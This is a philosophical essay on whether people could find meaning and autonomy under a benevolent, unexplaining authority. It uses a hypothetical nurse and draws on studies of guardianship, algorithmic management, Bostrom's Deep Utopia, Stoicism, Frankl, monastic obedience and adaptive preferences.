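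Studies of guardianship have the same problem in a worse form. American surveys of people who use disability services tend to find that those with guardians have fewer choices and are less likely to have ordinary paid jobs. But courts appoint guardians for people who already have more trouble managing. Suppose that 1,000 people have mild disabilities, of whom 80 per cent would do well with or without a guardian, and that 1,000 have severe disabilities, of whom 30 per cent would do well either way. If courts appoint guardians for 200 people in the mild group and 800 in the severe one, 40 per cent of the people with guardians will do well, compared with 70 per cent of those without, even though guardianship has no effect on anyone.

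Researchers can adjust for the severity of a disability, but records seldom show everything a judge saw. They would learn more by following people before and after a law that ended guardianship for everyone at once. Even then, jobs and choices would be easier to measure than meaning. Hatch's case shows better than the averages what an individual can lose, since her abilities were the same in the group home as in the shop.

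### Managed by an app

Software now does much of what a supervisor does for drivers, couriers and warehouse workers. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, called this *algorithmic management* and interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers. The app gave a driver a few seconds to accept each passenger and recorded how many she turned down, and passengers rated her with stars. If her acceptance rate or rating fell too low, she could lose access to the app and the income from it. Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, describe employers across many jobs using algorithms to direct workers by limiting what they see, to rate them continuously, and to reward or replace them automatically.

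The app that manages a driver's work may not explain its decisions, and she may find it hard to reach a person who knows the reasons for them. But it has authority over her only during working hours, and she may be able to find other work. The app is also not benevolent, so her distress is weak evidence of how she would feel under a system that looked after her.

Management by algorithm can leave workers with some kinds of autonomy while limiting others. *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (Wood et al., 2019) draws on interviews and a survey of people in Africa and South-East Asia who worked for clients through online platforms. Many valued being able to choose their tasks and hours. But because clients saw their ratings and could easily hire someone else, many also worked long and irregular hours, often alone. They formally had a wide range of options, but the rating system made some of them impractical.

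### A score without criteria

Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) is the most direct study in this field of an authority that does not explain itself. Rahman spent over three years observing a platform for skilled freelancers and interviewing its users. The platform once based freelancers' scores on clients' ratings in a way that everyone could follow. Nearly all freelancers ended up with excellent ratings, so the scores no longer helped clients much in choosing between them. The platform then replaced these scores with ones from an algorithm and did not disclose how it worked.

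The freelancers' prospects depended on the new score, but they could not tell what would raise it. Some experimented, for example by changing the kind of contract they took or the way they closed a project, and watched whether the score changed. Others limited their activity on the platform in case it lowered their score. How people reacted depended partly on how much they needed the platform for work and on whether their score had already dropped. Even successful freelancers could not relax, because they did not know which of their habits had made them successful.

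The platform had a respectable reason for keeping its formula secret, since it needed to tell good freelancers from mediocre ones and feared that people would manipulate a formula they understood. But the freelancers still had to guess or hold back. The nurse planning a hospice is in the same position when the authority refuses a step without saying why.

Managers may not understand the software's decisions either. The OECD's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. Most thought the software improved their decisions, but 27 per cent were concerned that they could not easily follow its logic. A worker in such a firm could ask her manager about a decision and still not learn the reason for it. The European Union's directive on platform work (2024) is meant to prevent this. It requires platforms to explain important automated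 decisions, give written reasons when they suspend or close an account, and have a person review such decisions on request. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so there is little evidence yet of how these explanations affect workers.

### Robots and meaningful work

In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (2024), Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev combined figures on industrial robots with surveys that asked workers across Europe whether they felt they were doing useful work and doing it well. In industries that adopted more robots, workers found their work less meaningful. They also reported less autonomy and weaker relationships with colleagues, but did not feel less competent.

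The loss of autonomy was concentrated among people with repetitive tasks. Those who worked with computers and could use them as their own tools were less affected. Doubling the number of robots lowered both meaningfulness and autonomy by only about one per cent, but some industries have increased their robots many times over, so the total effect could be larger.

An industrial robot does not manage anyone, but it may set the pace of a production line and leave people to feed it and clear up after it. The study therefore suggests that machines can make work less meaningful by leaving people the duller tasks, even without giving them orders. An authority that kept the nurse on her ward but took over every clinical judgement might harm her more than one that sent her to the wrong city, though she might still feel competent at her remaining tasks.

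This evidence concerns only meaning at work, and a factory worker may find more meaning in her family or her choir. The comparison is also between industries, which differ in other ways that the researchers could only partly account for.

### Small choices and advance notice

The residents in Connecticut gained control over their furniture and a plant, and they seem to have become livelier as a result. Drivers control their working hours, a much larger matter, and can still feel that the app controls them. So the number or size of the decisions left to people is a poor guide to how much they benefit. It may matter more whether they can use a choice without being penalised and whether they can count on keeping it. A nurse who organises her own rounds has this kind of choice if the authority leaves her ward alone, but she is closer to the freelancers if it quietly lowers her rating for each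 change she makes.

The effects of an authority not explaining itself are harder to determine. The clearest evidence comes from work platforms, where nobody assumes the company is benevolent. Care homes and guardianship provide less evidence because staff and guardians will usually answer questions. Perhaps the freelancers minded the secret score mainly because they distrusted the company, and people who trusted the authority would not mind the lack of explanation.

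Schulz's experiment gives some reason to doubt this. His visitors were friendly students whom the residents had no reason to distrust, yet the visits seemed to help only when residents knew that a visit was coming. Even kindness may do less good when people cannot anticipate it. This is another reason to give the nurse an end date, even without an explanation.

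## What people could still live for

An end date would let the nurse make plans, but she would still need something worth planning for. She could look for it in her own projects, in other people, or in trying to understand the world and whatever governs it. She could also willingly accept her place in an order she does not understand, as Stoics and monks have done.

### Purpose when nobody needs the result

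In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" condition, where human effort has no practical use because machines do everything better. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom considers the loss of paid work a fairly superficial problem. The deeper problem is that even self-improvement would become redundant. Nanobots could exercise a person's body while she slept, and a machine could write new skills into her brain, so she would have no practical reason to train or study.

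In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. Shortcuts threaten purpose because nobody has to make the effort if a machine will produce the result on request. He compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape, and wonders what would give people's lives shape if those necessities disappeared.

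People can be governed without being redundant. The authority decides where the nurse works, but it still needs her to turn patients in the night. However, an authority that settles important matters might also ensure that things turn out well whatever people do, and then she could have a version of Bostrom's problem even on a busy ward.

### Games

Bostrom calls his first remedy artificial purpose. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but only if she gets it there with a golf club. Doing it the hard way is part of her goal, so a machine cannot achieve the goal for her.

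The philosopher Bernard Suits had a similar idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In his longer definition, a player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. She follows rules that forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and she accepts those rules just because they make the activity possible. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, prefers the term "artificial projects", because the definition also covers running a marathon and even Amundsen's and Scott's journeys to the South Pole. The nurse could train for a marathon under any authority that left her evenings free, whether or not it explained itself.

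Danaher took up Suits's idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). According to Nyholm and Rüther's literature survey, *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics* (2023), he thinks games could make a life meaningful even though their goals are trivial and don't matter outside the game. Wolf would disagree about at least some games, since living for Sudoku is one of her examples of a life without meaning. Danaher's view is more plausible for demanding games. A climbing team needs courage, judgement and loyalty, which are worth having even if nobody needs the team to reach the summit.

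Suits voices his own doubt through his hero, the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who fears that people in a utopia would not think their lives worth living if they believed they were only playing games. They might then persuade themselves that the houses they built for fun were really needed. An authority that worried about morale could create the same belief simply by not revealing which jobs it didn't need people to do.

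### When success is certain

Most games also need an uncertain outcome. *Book Review*, a discussion of Bostrom's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary world where weightlifting is fully understood. A computer uses a lifter's genes and training plan to predict exactly how much she will be able to lift in two years, and it is never wrong. A few people with the best genes compete to follow the plan most perfectly, until one loses because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. The reviewer doubts that this would still be a sport.

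A computer's prediction that a weightlifter will lift a certain weight removes the suspense, but her effort still has a point because her success depends on her training. An authority does more damage if it brings about the same result whether or not she tries.

Danaher and Nyholm's account of achievement, which Nyholm and Rüther summarise, helps to explain the damage. On their account, a person deserves praise for a result if it is valuable, she played an important part in causing it, it took effort, and she made that effort voluntarily and enthusiastically. When the authority guarantees a result, the result is just as valuable and she may work just as hard, but she may not have played an important part in causing it.

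Suppose the nurse sets up a scheme to train new staff for night work. If she works at it, the night rota has a 60 per cent chance of being full within two years. If she does nothing, it has a 10 per cent chance. Her effort therefore adds 50 percentage points if the authority does not repair failures. Now suppose the authority repairs nine failures out of ten by sending trained staff from elsewhere. The chance of a full rota is then 96 per cent if she tries (60 plus nine-tenths of the remaining 40) and 91 per cent if she does not (10 plus nine-tenths of 90), so her effort adds only 5 points. In general, if the authority repairs a fraction *r* of all failures, it multiplies the difference she makes by 1 − *r*. If it repairs every failure, she makes no difference to whether the rota is full.

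The nurse's successes may still be her own. If a swimmer pulls a child out of the sea, she has saved the child, even if a nearby lifeguard would otherwise have done it. Likewise, in 60 cases out of 100 the nurse fills the rota without the authority's help. But if the authority makes its repairs secretly, she cannot tell these cases from the 36 in which it filled the gaps. When the rota is full, she can therefore be only about 63 per cent confident that her scheme worked. The authority could remove this doubt by telling people whenever it had stepped in, without giving a reason.

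### Rescue and repair

A benevolent authority would have to correct some failures. If the nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, it should correct the mistake, because the patient should not have to suffer to give the nurse's work a point. It has much less reason to intervene when a failure harms only the person who risked it, so if the nurse writes a bad novel, it can leave the novel as it is.

Some projects seem to need real danger. *Book Review* discusses Bostrom's passing suggestion that a utopia might contain zones where nobody would be rescued, so climbing Everest there would carry a real risk of death. The reviewer asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. She might have agreed on a safe word beforehand, but it is hard to say whether the law should also allow zones without one. The reviewer adds that politics could be a source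 of meaning in a utopia, since people would still have to settle questions like this. Under the authority, they could do this only if it let them decide.

Most climbers do not need such a zone, because rescue does not undo a failure. A helicopter that lifts an injured climber off the mountain saves her life, but she still has not reached the summit. To undo the failure, it would have to carry her to the top and let her believe she had walked there. An authority can therefore protect people from the worst consequences of their projects without guaranteeing that the projects succeed.

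### People who stop acting

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher fears that robots and AI will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible moral agents. People would become moral *patients*, the philosophers' term for beings whom others can treat well or badly. They might live comfortably, but without the agency that most objectivist theories of meaning require.

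Chan replies in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher needs to support two assumptions: that AI will be friendly instead of simply destroying people, and that people will largely give in to the temptation to rely on it too much. The first holds in the nurse's case because the authority is benevolent. The second depends partly on how the authority treats failure. If her training scheme adds 50 percentage points to the chance of a full rota, it is worth giving up her evenings for. If it adds only 5, she might reasonably stay at home. An authority that repairs nearly everything therefore makes it sensible for people to stop acting.

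Superior machines do not have this effect by themselves. Lederman points out that chess has never been more popular, over twenty years after Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue, and that nobody gave up the high jump when aeroplanes were invented. A chess program plays better than any human, but it does not step in to save a losing player. Lee Sedol, a Go champion who lost to a Google program in 2016 and later retired, felt differently. "Even if I become the number one," he said, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated." Like the campaigner who wanted her town to govern itself, he wanted to have no superior, and a player with that ambition loses something when a machine can beat everyone.

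### Being the person someone wants

Games have goals that people invent for themselves. Bostrom thinks other people can supply more natural ones. Suppose Anna cares about what Ben wants, and Ben wants her to do something herself. If she has a machine do it, she hasn't done what he wants. *Book Review* finds one version of this idea gimmicky, where one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. But ordinary life has better examples. A couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding want his own thoughts, and might be disappointed by a better speech written by a machine. A tradition may also require its followers to perform the rites themselves.

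The nurse has several purposes of this kind. An old man on her ward likes her to sit with him before he goes to sleep, and her father wants her beside him when he is dying. The authority could send someone more skilful or a more patient machine, but both men want her company in particular.

Caring for other people may not last as a source of purpose. Lederman reports Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might one day give up raising their children. A robot could teach a child better and would never snap at her, so a parent who insisted on doing it would be putting his own wish to be needed before the child's good. Lederman is not sure that this is right, because much care meets small needs, and the value of people helping one another might outweigh the fact that they do it worse. That reply holds for a parent who reads a bedtime story badly, but not for a nurse who gives an injection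 badly. An authority that reserved injections for machines would still leave the nurse the work where it matters most who does it, such as keeping patients company. But if her patients came to prefer a machine's company, she would lose that purpose too.

An authority can also spoil relationships by managing them. Nyholm and Rüther imagine a person whose phone suggests that he send his partner flowers and offers him a menu of affectionate messages. The two meet only on days when the system predicts they will be in the right mood. Suppose the authority noticed that the nurse was low after the refusal and prompted a friend to call. If it only reminded him, as a note in his diary might, and he called because he was worried about her, she has lost nothing. If it also wrote what he said, she has in effect spent the evening talking to the authority. Because the authority does not tell her what it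 does, she may begin to wonder whether it wrote every kind word she hears.

A nurse should probably not look to the authority for appreciation. Nyholm and Rüther discuss Catrin Misselhorn's argument that people who seek recognition from a robot treat themselves as objects, because they act as if they did not need a meeting of minds. If the authority has no mind, its praise gives the nurse less than a patient's thanks would. Misselhorn's argument would not apply if the authority had a mind, but the nurse would still learn little from unexplained praise about what she had done well.

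### Studying the authority

Inquiry could keep much of its value even if machines made every discovery. Lederman grew up believing that making a discovery was one of the best things a person could do, and he dreads a future in which machines make all of them. But he now thinks that being first matters less than what a discovery brings about. If we learned that an alien had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse. Understanding some truths, such as those about the nature of our existence, also seems good no matter who found them first.

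The authority would give people something new to investigate, because nobody knows why it decides as it does. Suppose 200 nurses compare their applications and find that it approved 70 of the 100 from well-staffed wards but only 30 of the 100 from short-staffed ones. No human knew this before, and the next applicant can use it. The nurses still couldn't tell whether the authority was protecting patients or avoiding the cost of temporary staff, since they would expect the same pattern from both. To help tell these aims apart, they could look for wards where the safest rota was not the cheapest.

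People might never finish such work, especially if the aim is beyond human understanding, and the authority might change its patterns once people had found them. Lederman has a similar worry. He now understands enough science and art to feel part of a joint effort, even though his own work is "off in a little backwater of human thought", but he fears that he could not feel part of the projects of machines whose work was as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach. Still, people have found meaning in incomplete inquiries into a mind they thought far above their own. Kepler described astronomers as priests of God with regard to the book of nature, and he did not expect to finish the book. The authority would have to let people investigate, however. If it planted clues to keep them happily occupied, their research would be closer to one of Suits's games than they believed.

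Contemplation may be enough for a meaningful life if, as some philosophers hold, meaning does not always depend on agency. Nyholm and Rüther describe a proposal by Knell and Rüther to revive Aristotle's ideal of the contemplative life for a world where machines do the work. Hammerton reports a similar disagreement between Bostrom and Metz. On Metz's theory, people in a deep utopia would lack an ingredient of meaning because they could no longer produce anything of value. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good things around them. He also thinks urgent needs now keep us from noticing "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors. Wolf would probably side with Metz, since she also asks for more than admiration. The nurse has less need to settle the question because she has patients to look after as well as to love.

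New sources of meaning may not replace old ones. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, argues that what gives a person's life meaning depends on her history, so some losses cannot be made up even when good alternatives exist. He is writing about people who lose their jobs, but the same is true of a nurse who can no longer open the hospice she has planned for years in her home city, even if she is offered a place in a choir and a research group instead.

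Lederman compares his sense of loss to the decline of the dialects in an Italian valley, where each village had its own words for chestnut dishes. The old people grieve for the dialects, though few want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. He thinks a later generation could live well without the work he values, and would be right to value other things. People born under the authority might likewise feel no loss. The main difficulty for anyone who looks for meaning in acceptance is telling whether such people would be wise or merely used to the authority.

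### The actor and the dog

Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who was born a slave in the first century AD, told his students to think of themselves as actors in a play. The playwright decides whether the play is long or short and whether a person plays a beggar or an official. The actor's job is to play the part well. On this view the nurse can live well on either ward, because living well depends on how she nurses, which the authority does not control.

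An actor knows his part, though, and the authority has not told the nurse hers. Epictetus thought that people could work out what to do from the names of the roles they already have, such as son, brother or citizen. So the nurse can act well as a nurse, a friend and a daughter without knowing whether the authority has a further role for her.

The nurse can also accept her refusal as a Stoic would and still keep trying. Epictetus quotes the earlier Stoic Chrysippus as saying that, as long as he did not know what was coming, he would choose what suited his nature, such as health. If he knew that he was fated to be ill, he would want to be ill, just as a foot with a mind would want to get muddy when the walk required it. The nurse has not been told what the larger plan requires of her, so she has every reason to apply again next year, and to take a second refusal calmly.

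Hippolytus, a third-century Christian writer, attributes to Zeno and Chrysippus the image of a dog tied to a moving cart. The dog can follow willingly or be dragged, but it goes where the cart goes either way. Following willingly makes the journey more comfortable, but not obviously more meaningful, since the cart may not be going anywhere worthwhile.

The Stoics could answer this because they believed that a wise and good providence governs events, and that human reason is part of it. Accepting fate meant agreeing with something they had grounds to admire. The nurse would need similar grounds to accept the authority, and trusting without reasons is difficult even when the one she trusts is supposed to be God. Nobody can overrule fate, but people built the authority and may be able to change it or switch it off, so she should find out how far they still can before she decides to go along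 with it.

### Frankl on attitude

The Viennese psychiatrist Viktor Frankl survived Auschwitz and other concentration camps. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946), he wrote that guards could take everything from a prisoner except the freedom to choose his attitude to what was happening. He thought people find meaning by doing or making something, by experiencing something or loving someone, and by the attitude they take towards suffering they cannot avoid.

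Frankl meant *cannot avoid* strictly. If a person can remove the cause of her suffering, he thought the meaningful thing to do is remove it, and that suffering needlessly is masochism. So the nurse should first appeal, if there is anywhere to appeal. If that fails, she can still choose her attitude. But an authority cannot excuse its refusals by saying that she could bear them nobly.

One of Frankl's patients was an elderly doctor who could not get over his wife's death. Frankl asked what would have happened if he had died first. The doctor said that she would have suffered terribly, and Frankl replied that he had spared her this suffering, but now had to mourn her himself. The doctor shook his hand and left. His attitude changed because he saw how his loss was connected to someone he loved. The nurse might be able to see her refusal in the same way if she knew that it had kept a night nurse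 on the ward. Without that fact, she can only imagine a consoling reason.

Frankl also considered meanings that people could not understand. He asked a therapy group whether an ape that researchers repeatedly punctured to develop a polio serum could grasp the meaning of its suffering. They agreed that it could not, because the meaning belonged to the human world. He then asked whether there might be a further world in which human suffering had a meaning that humans could not grasp.

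The example shows that suffering can serve a purpose beyond the sufferer's understanding, but the serum matters to people, and the ape gets nothing from it. Even if the ape understood the research perfectly, it might ask why this should reconcile it to the needle. Nagel thought we might ask the same if we learned that we were being raised for food. An aim beyond human understanding could therefore give the nurse's posting a point without making it meaningful to her.

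### Obedience in a monastery

Monks show that people can find meaning in carrying out orders without knowing the reasons for them. In his sixth-century *Rule*, Benedict of Nursia told monks to obey a superior at once, as if the command came from God. A monk given a task that seems impossible may explain why, patiently and at a suitable moment, but if the superior insists, the monk must obey and trust in God's help. Many monks have thought that giving up their own will in this way made their lives worth living.

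But a monk chooses this life, and Benedict tried to make sure the choice was deliberate. A newcomer had to keep knocking for four or five days before the monks let him in. Over the following year they read him the whole *Rule* three times, telling him that he was free to leave if he could not keep it. He promised to obey only after that. He also knew what his obedience was for, even if he did not know why the abbot had sent him to the kitchen, because the monastery openly professed its aim of seeking and serving God. The monastery therefore left much less unexplained than the authority does.

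The monks also chose their abbot, who had to consult them all on important matters, including the youngest. The nurse has had no year as a novice, nobody reads her a rule, and nobody asks for her advice. She could still accept each posting as a discipline, which might make her more patient and less attached to getting her way. But she could not dedicate that discipline to the authority's aim, as a monk dedicates his to God, because she does not know the aim.

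People born under the authority would be more like the children whom medieval parents gave to monasteries. In the ninth century a monk named Gottschalk, whose family had given him to the abbey of Fulda as a boy, asked a church synod to release him. His abbot argued that the parents' offering bound the child. Other such children presumably grew into devout monks and never thought of leaving. We cannot tell from their staying whether they had embraced the life or had no alternative.

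### Sour grapes

Philosophers call a desire an *adaptive preference* if it has shrunk or changed to fit what a person can have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and comes to believe, without choosing to, that they are sour. Elster contrasts him with a person who deliberately trains herself to want what she can get, as a Stoic or a monk might. She usually comes to value what she has more highly, rather than thinking less of what she can't have, as the fox does.

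After three years, the nurse says she no longer wants to move. She may have come to love her ward, or she may have told herself that the other city is noisy and unfriendly. She would sound equally content either way. Elster suggests that a preference that comes from learning tends to survive when the old options return, while an adaptive one tends to reverse.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes how far people can adapt to deprivation. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, she met women who had been badly malnourished and had lacked clean water. Before a government programme taught them about their situation, they had not been angry, because they did not know that they were malnourished or that their water was unhealthy. Nussbaum concludes that a government should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and not only by whether they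 are satisfied.

The women she described lacked food and water, which a benevolent authority would provide, so people's contentment under it could not be hiding hunger. But it might be hiding the loss of something else, such as a say in how they live. The authority's silence makes it easier to adapt to such a loss, since people cannot miss options they do not know it has ruled out.

The objection can go too far, because anyone who dismisses a person's contentment as mere adaptation claims to know her interests better than she does, which is the usual complaint about paternalists. Uma Narayan has described women in a Muslim community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. They could say what they disliked about veiling and what they gained from it, and they had weighed the two. Their options were limited, but they accepted veiling as a considered judgement, unlike the fox who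 decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Adapted preferences do not by themselves make a life meaningless. On Wolf's view, the nurse's love of her ward contributes to a meaningful life even if it began because she had no alternative. The objection is stronger against the claim that acceptance itself gives life meaning. If she has merely stopped wanting what the authority refuses, she has not embraced its order, and her peace of mind adds little beyond comfort.

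### A real chance to leave

To tell whether someone endorses her situation or is only resigned to it, we can ask whether she would still accept it if she knew the alternatives and had a real chance to take one. Elster gives a reason to think this test would work. If a person wants to do something and is equally free to do it or not, her desire cannot now depend on a lack of options.

The authority could apply this test to the nurse by offering her the post in the other city, telling her honestly about the work and the rents there, paying for the move, and keeping her present job open for six months. If she stays, she is probably not like the fox. Accepting at once would show that her contentment was resignation. But she might also stay because she suspects that the offer is a test of loyalty, and an authority that never explains itself would have trouble convincing her otherwise.

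Her answer would concern only her life on the ward. She could turn down the move because she loves her patients and still think the authority had no business refusing it three years ago. To learn whether she accepts the authority, someone would have to offer her a way out of its control altogether. Even then, as long as it hid its governing aim, she wouldn't know what she was agreeing to serve, so she could endorse her life under the authority but not its aim.

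The test also fails to detect desires that someone has implanted. Taylor's Sisyphus would refuse to leave his hill even if the gods opened a road to the nearest town, because the drug makes him want to stay. We can also require that a person's acceptance survive learning how she came by it. The nurse might be shaken to learn that the authority had put something in the ward's coffee, but unmoved to learn only that three years of good company had changed her mind. But a strong enough drug could make Sisyphus indifferent to this news as well, so a test that relies on a person's own reactions cannot detect an authority that controls those reactions.

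Leaving also has to be a practical possibility. *Book Review* asks whether a deep utopia would have its own Amish, people who choose hard farm labour over constant bliss. The actual Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, give their members a choice about whether to stay. They baptise people only when they are old enough to decide for themselves, and by most estimates well over four in five of those who grow up Amish choose to join. This is weaker evidence of endorsement than it looks, because leaving is very hard for people who mostly finished school at about fourteen and have nearly everyone they love inside the community.

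An authority could make the choice to live under it fairer by keeping some towns outside its control and letting young people live in one for a year or two, with money and a welcome both when they arrive and when they return. If it governed the whole world, there would be no such towns. Someone born under it could sincerely say they were glad of it, but neither they nor anyone else would have much to compare it with.
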